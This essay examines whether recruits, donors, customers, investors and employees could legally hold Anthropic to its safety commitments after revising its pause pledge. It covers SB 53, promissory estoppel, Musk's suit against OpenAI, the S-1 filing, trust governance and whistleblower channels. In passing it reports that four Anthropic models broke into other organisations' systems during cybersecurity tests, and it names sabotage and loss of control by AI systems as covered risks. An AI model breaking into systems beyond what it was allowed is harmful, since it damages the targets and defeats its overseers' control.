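In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, and said that the RSP would remain its voluntary safety policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control over them. It is broader than the RSP in some respects, because Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the RSP in February 2026.

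Its critics think it is weaker in the areas that matter most. If Nathan Calvin is right that it sets no binding limits on internal use, that is a serious gap, because the main danger may come from AI systems that help build their successors.

Once the law lets an attorney general fine a company for failing to follow its framework, a sensible lawyer will want the framework to promise only what the company is certain to do. Anything more ambitious goes into a voluntary policy, where missing a target brings only embarrassment. This keeps lawyers from weakening ambitious policies and lets companies set goals they may miss. But the state cannot enforce the commitments most likely to attract a worried recruit, such as the pause commitment, which was in the RSP, a voluntary policy.

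Anthropic could copy its firmest RSP promises into its compliance framework, where California could enforce them. The company already says it will maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, so it would give up little by making that promise enforceable.

### Could a recruit sue?

American courts sometimes enforce a promise that is not part of a contract, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. A California court would ask whether the company made a clear promise, whether the recruit relied on it reasonably and foreseeably, and whether that reliance harmed her.

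A legal claim based on the published policy fails early because Anthropic reserved the right to amend it. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), California's Supreme Court considered a firmer promise. The telephone company had told its managers in 1986 that it would find them other posts if their jobs disappeared, and that this would remain its policy unless a change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992 anyway. The court sided with the company, holding that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and doesn't take away benefits that employees have already earned. Anthropic kept its pause commitment for 29 months. Notice might be the weakest part of its defence, since it published version 3.0 on the day that version took effect.

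A recruit would have a stronger claim if she relied on what somebody told her. If a manager at Anthropic told her, in answer to a direct question, that the company would stop, a court might find that clear enough. If the manager knew it was false, the recruit could also claim fraud. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), the same court allowed a fraud claim by a man who had moved from New York to Los Angeles after an employer allegedly lied to him about job security and its finances. An old California labour statute also awards double damages to workers who relocate because of knowingly false statements about the kind of work. That statute would be hard to apply to a safety policy, and nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic's staff lied.

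Her largest difficulty would be proving harm. Suppose she turned down a job paying $100,000 a year more, worked at Anthropic for two years, and received shares now worth $3 million. Even after subtracting the $200,000 in lost salary, she is $2.8 million better off. She regrets having helped to build something she considers dangerous, but courts do not usually award damages for that. A judge would also be unlikely to order Anthropic to stop training models because one employee had expected it to.

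She could have protected herself better with a contract. Executives often negotiate the right to leave on good terms if the company changes their job in specified ways. A safety researcher with several offers could ask for similar terms, such as keeping her unvested shares if she leaves because the company weakened a named commitment. This would also make it slightly more expensive for the company to break that commitment.

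### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI is the main court test of whether a donor has legal recourse after relying on an AI company's promises. Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He said Sam Altman and others had assured him it would remain a charity working for the public, and that they had enriched themselves by building a business on top of it. At trial he argued that they had breached a charitable trust and profited unjustly.

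In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit against OpenAI (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted their finding. Musk said he would appeal. Because the jury decided the case on the deadline, the verdict did not establish whether OpenAI had made him a binding promise or broken one.

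Musk had a better case than most donors. He had given the money to OpenAI itself, he had years of correspondence with its founders, and a charity's founding purpose has legal force that a framework lacks. Someone who gave to METR because Anthropic had promised to pause gave to an organisation that did what it said it would do. Donors normally cannot take back a completed gift unless both sides agreed on a condition beforehand. American courts are more willing to enforce a donor's promise to a charity, and the standard statement of contract law recommends enforcing such pledges even without proof that the charity relied on them.

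The deadline could defeat other claims too. In California a person usually has two years to sue over a spoken promise and three years to sue for fraud, and the three years start when they discover the facts or should have. If a recruit's two years began with version 3.0, she has until February 2028. Anthropic could argue that they began in October 2024, when it added the footnote about careless rivals, in which case they have already run out. That argument would be stronger against a recruit who read the footnote at the time.

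### Customers and false advertising

Consumer law covers a company's statements about its own conduct as well as its products. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court ruled that Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as advertising, so a Californian could sue over alleged falsehoods in it. Nike settled for $1.5 million. Since voters tightened the law in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the deception.

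A recruit or a donor has bought nothing from Anthropic. A customer who paid for Claude because of the pause commitment might have a claim, but would probably recover no more than the subscription fee. So the person with the least at stake may have the simplest claim. They would still have to show that the statement was misleading when they paid, and if Anthropic sincerely meant the promise in 2024, revising it in 2026 did not make the original statement a lie.

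The Federal Trade Commission can act without finding an injured customer. It has also dealt with the situation Habryka imagined, in which a website rewrites its privacy policy and then shares its users' data. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, a publisher of reading courses, of unfairly applying a looser privacy policy to information the company had collected under a stricter one. Gateway settled. But its customers had given it specific information under the old terms, which it still held. It is much less clear what Anthropic's recruits gave the company, apart from their work.

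### What Anthropic told investors

Investors have the strongest legal rights of anyone who might rely on a safety policy, because a company that sells shares to the public is liable for material falsehoods in its prospectus. Someone who bought those shares and lost money usually does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, or even that they read the prospectus.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gave prospective shareholders few firm safety promises. Anthropic wrote that specialists analyse each new model for abilities that could help attackers, and that it decides case by case about development and release and may delay, restrict or withhold a model. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, an opinion piece, Rohan Sharma (2026), an adviser on AI standards, considered the safeguards substantive but asked what would happen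 to them if a delay meant missing a revenue target. Because the process is case by case, Anthropic can decide differently next time without contradicting anything it told investors.

Anthropic was far more forthcoming about danger, spending about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 on risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its admission that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also conceded that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was still playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to look like a normal business.

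These warnings help the public, and they also protect the company, because an investor who loses money after an accident will have been warned of the risk in the prospectus. That protection has limits, because a company can mislead people by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for repeating old warnings about privacy after it had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data. Anthropic avoided this problem in at least one case by disclosing that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

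Courts also distinguish vague ideals from factual claims that can be checked. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders lost a case in 2017 over the company's ethics code, which its chief executive had allegedly violated while promoting it, because the judges considered such a code aspirational. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy, a coal company, a court let shareholders proceed with claims about the company's specific statements on its safety record. "We put safety first" resembles the ethics code, while "We activated ASL-3 protections before releasing this model" is closer to Massey's statements. An investor could sue over the ASL-3 statement if it were false and the share price fell when the truth came out.

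None of this helps people who dislike the February revision, which Anthropic had announced eight months before the filing. Investors who bought earlier, in private funding rounds, would generally have to prove that somebody knowingly or recklessly misled them, and most of them have made a lot of money.

### Who inside Anthropic can insist on a pause

Shareholders might hope instead to use Anthropic's corporate structure to hold it to its mission. As a public benefit corporation, it has a legal duty to balance their financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Google put "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but that motto bound nobody, as Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders with as little as $2 million of a listed company's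 stock can sue if it fails to strike this balance. However, judges there will defer to almost any informed decision by directors without a personal stake in it, and employees and the public cannot sue.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power, but it elects only three of the seven directors on its own. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders control 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but the nominee needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that if the trustees disagreed with the company's decisions, they would have to try to remove directors and might not be able to remove a majority.

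To enforce the trust agreement in court, an outside investor must meet a much higher threshold than the one in Delaware's statute. Rohan Sharma found that outside investors can sue only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. With Anthropic worth about $1 trillion, that stake would cost somewhat less than $100 billion, because some of the company's shares carry no votes. The trustees, the founders' holding company and Anthropic can also enforce the agreement.

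Employees will get a special class of share that lets them vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Disappointed recruits could use their votes to defend the trust, but staff could also use theirs to help the founders get around it.

Rohan Sharma also recommends that boards plan how they would pay for a 90-day delay, which is similar to a promise Anthropic made about its finances and dropped in 2024. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to about $800 billion of computing power. Some of its contracts require minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. It could easily afford to postpone one training run, because customers would keep paying for existing models. A long halt while rivals released better models would be harder to afford.

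Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that the company had unilaterally postponed its next training run. A company's freedom to change course makes its promises hard to enforce, but here it also allowed Anthropic to be more careful than it had told investors to expect.

Large investors can also appeal to a company directly. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to delay its listing until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the speed of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Anthropic went ahead with the listing in November.

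### Reporting a breach from inside

Employees are the people most likely to notice when a company departs from its framework. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for them: an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's products, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

SB 53 requires large developers to give some of their staff an anonymous reporting channel. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and inform its directors at least once a quarter. It may not punish those employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. This is one of the few provisions in the new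 laws that let an individual go to court without waiting for an official to act.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher who trains models may not qualify. But SB 53 also made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published framework, and California already protects any worker who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or to a manager. Other employees are therefore protected if they report that their company appears to have violated its framework. This partly answers the complaint in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated.

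An Anthropic employee would need to know which of the company's two frameworks contains a broken commitment before deciding whether it is safe to report it. An employee who reports a violation of the compliance framework is reporting a suspected breach of California law. If she reports a violation of the RSP alone, she may have to rely on the company's own promise not to retaliate, unless Anthropic has also misled the public or the violation creates a serious danger.

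She would also need to be careful about whom she told, because SB 53 does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people to whom staff may safely disclose a problem. Whatever the truth about Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI, an employee who dealt with METR, as he did, could not assume that the law would protect what she told METR, even if METR needed to know it.
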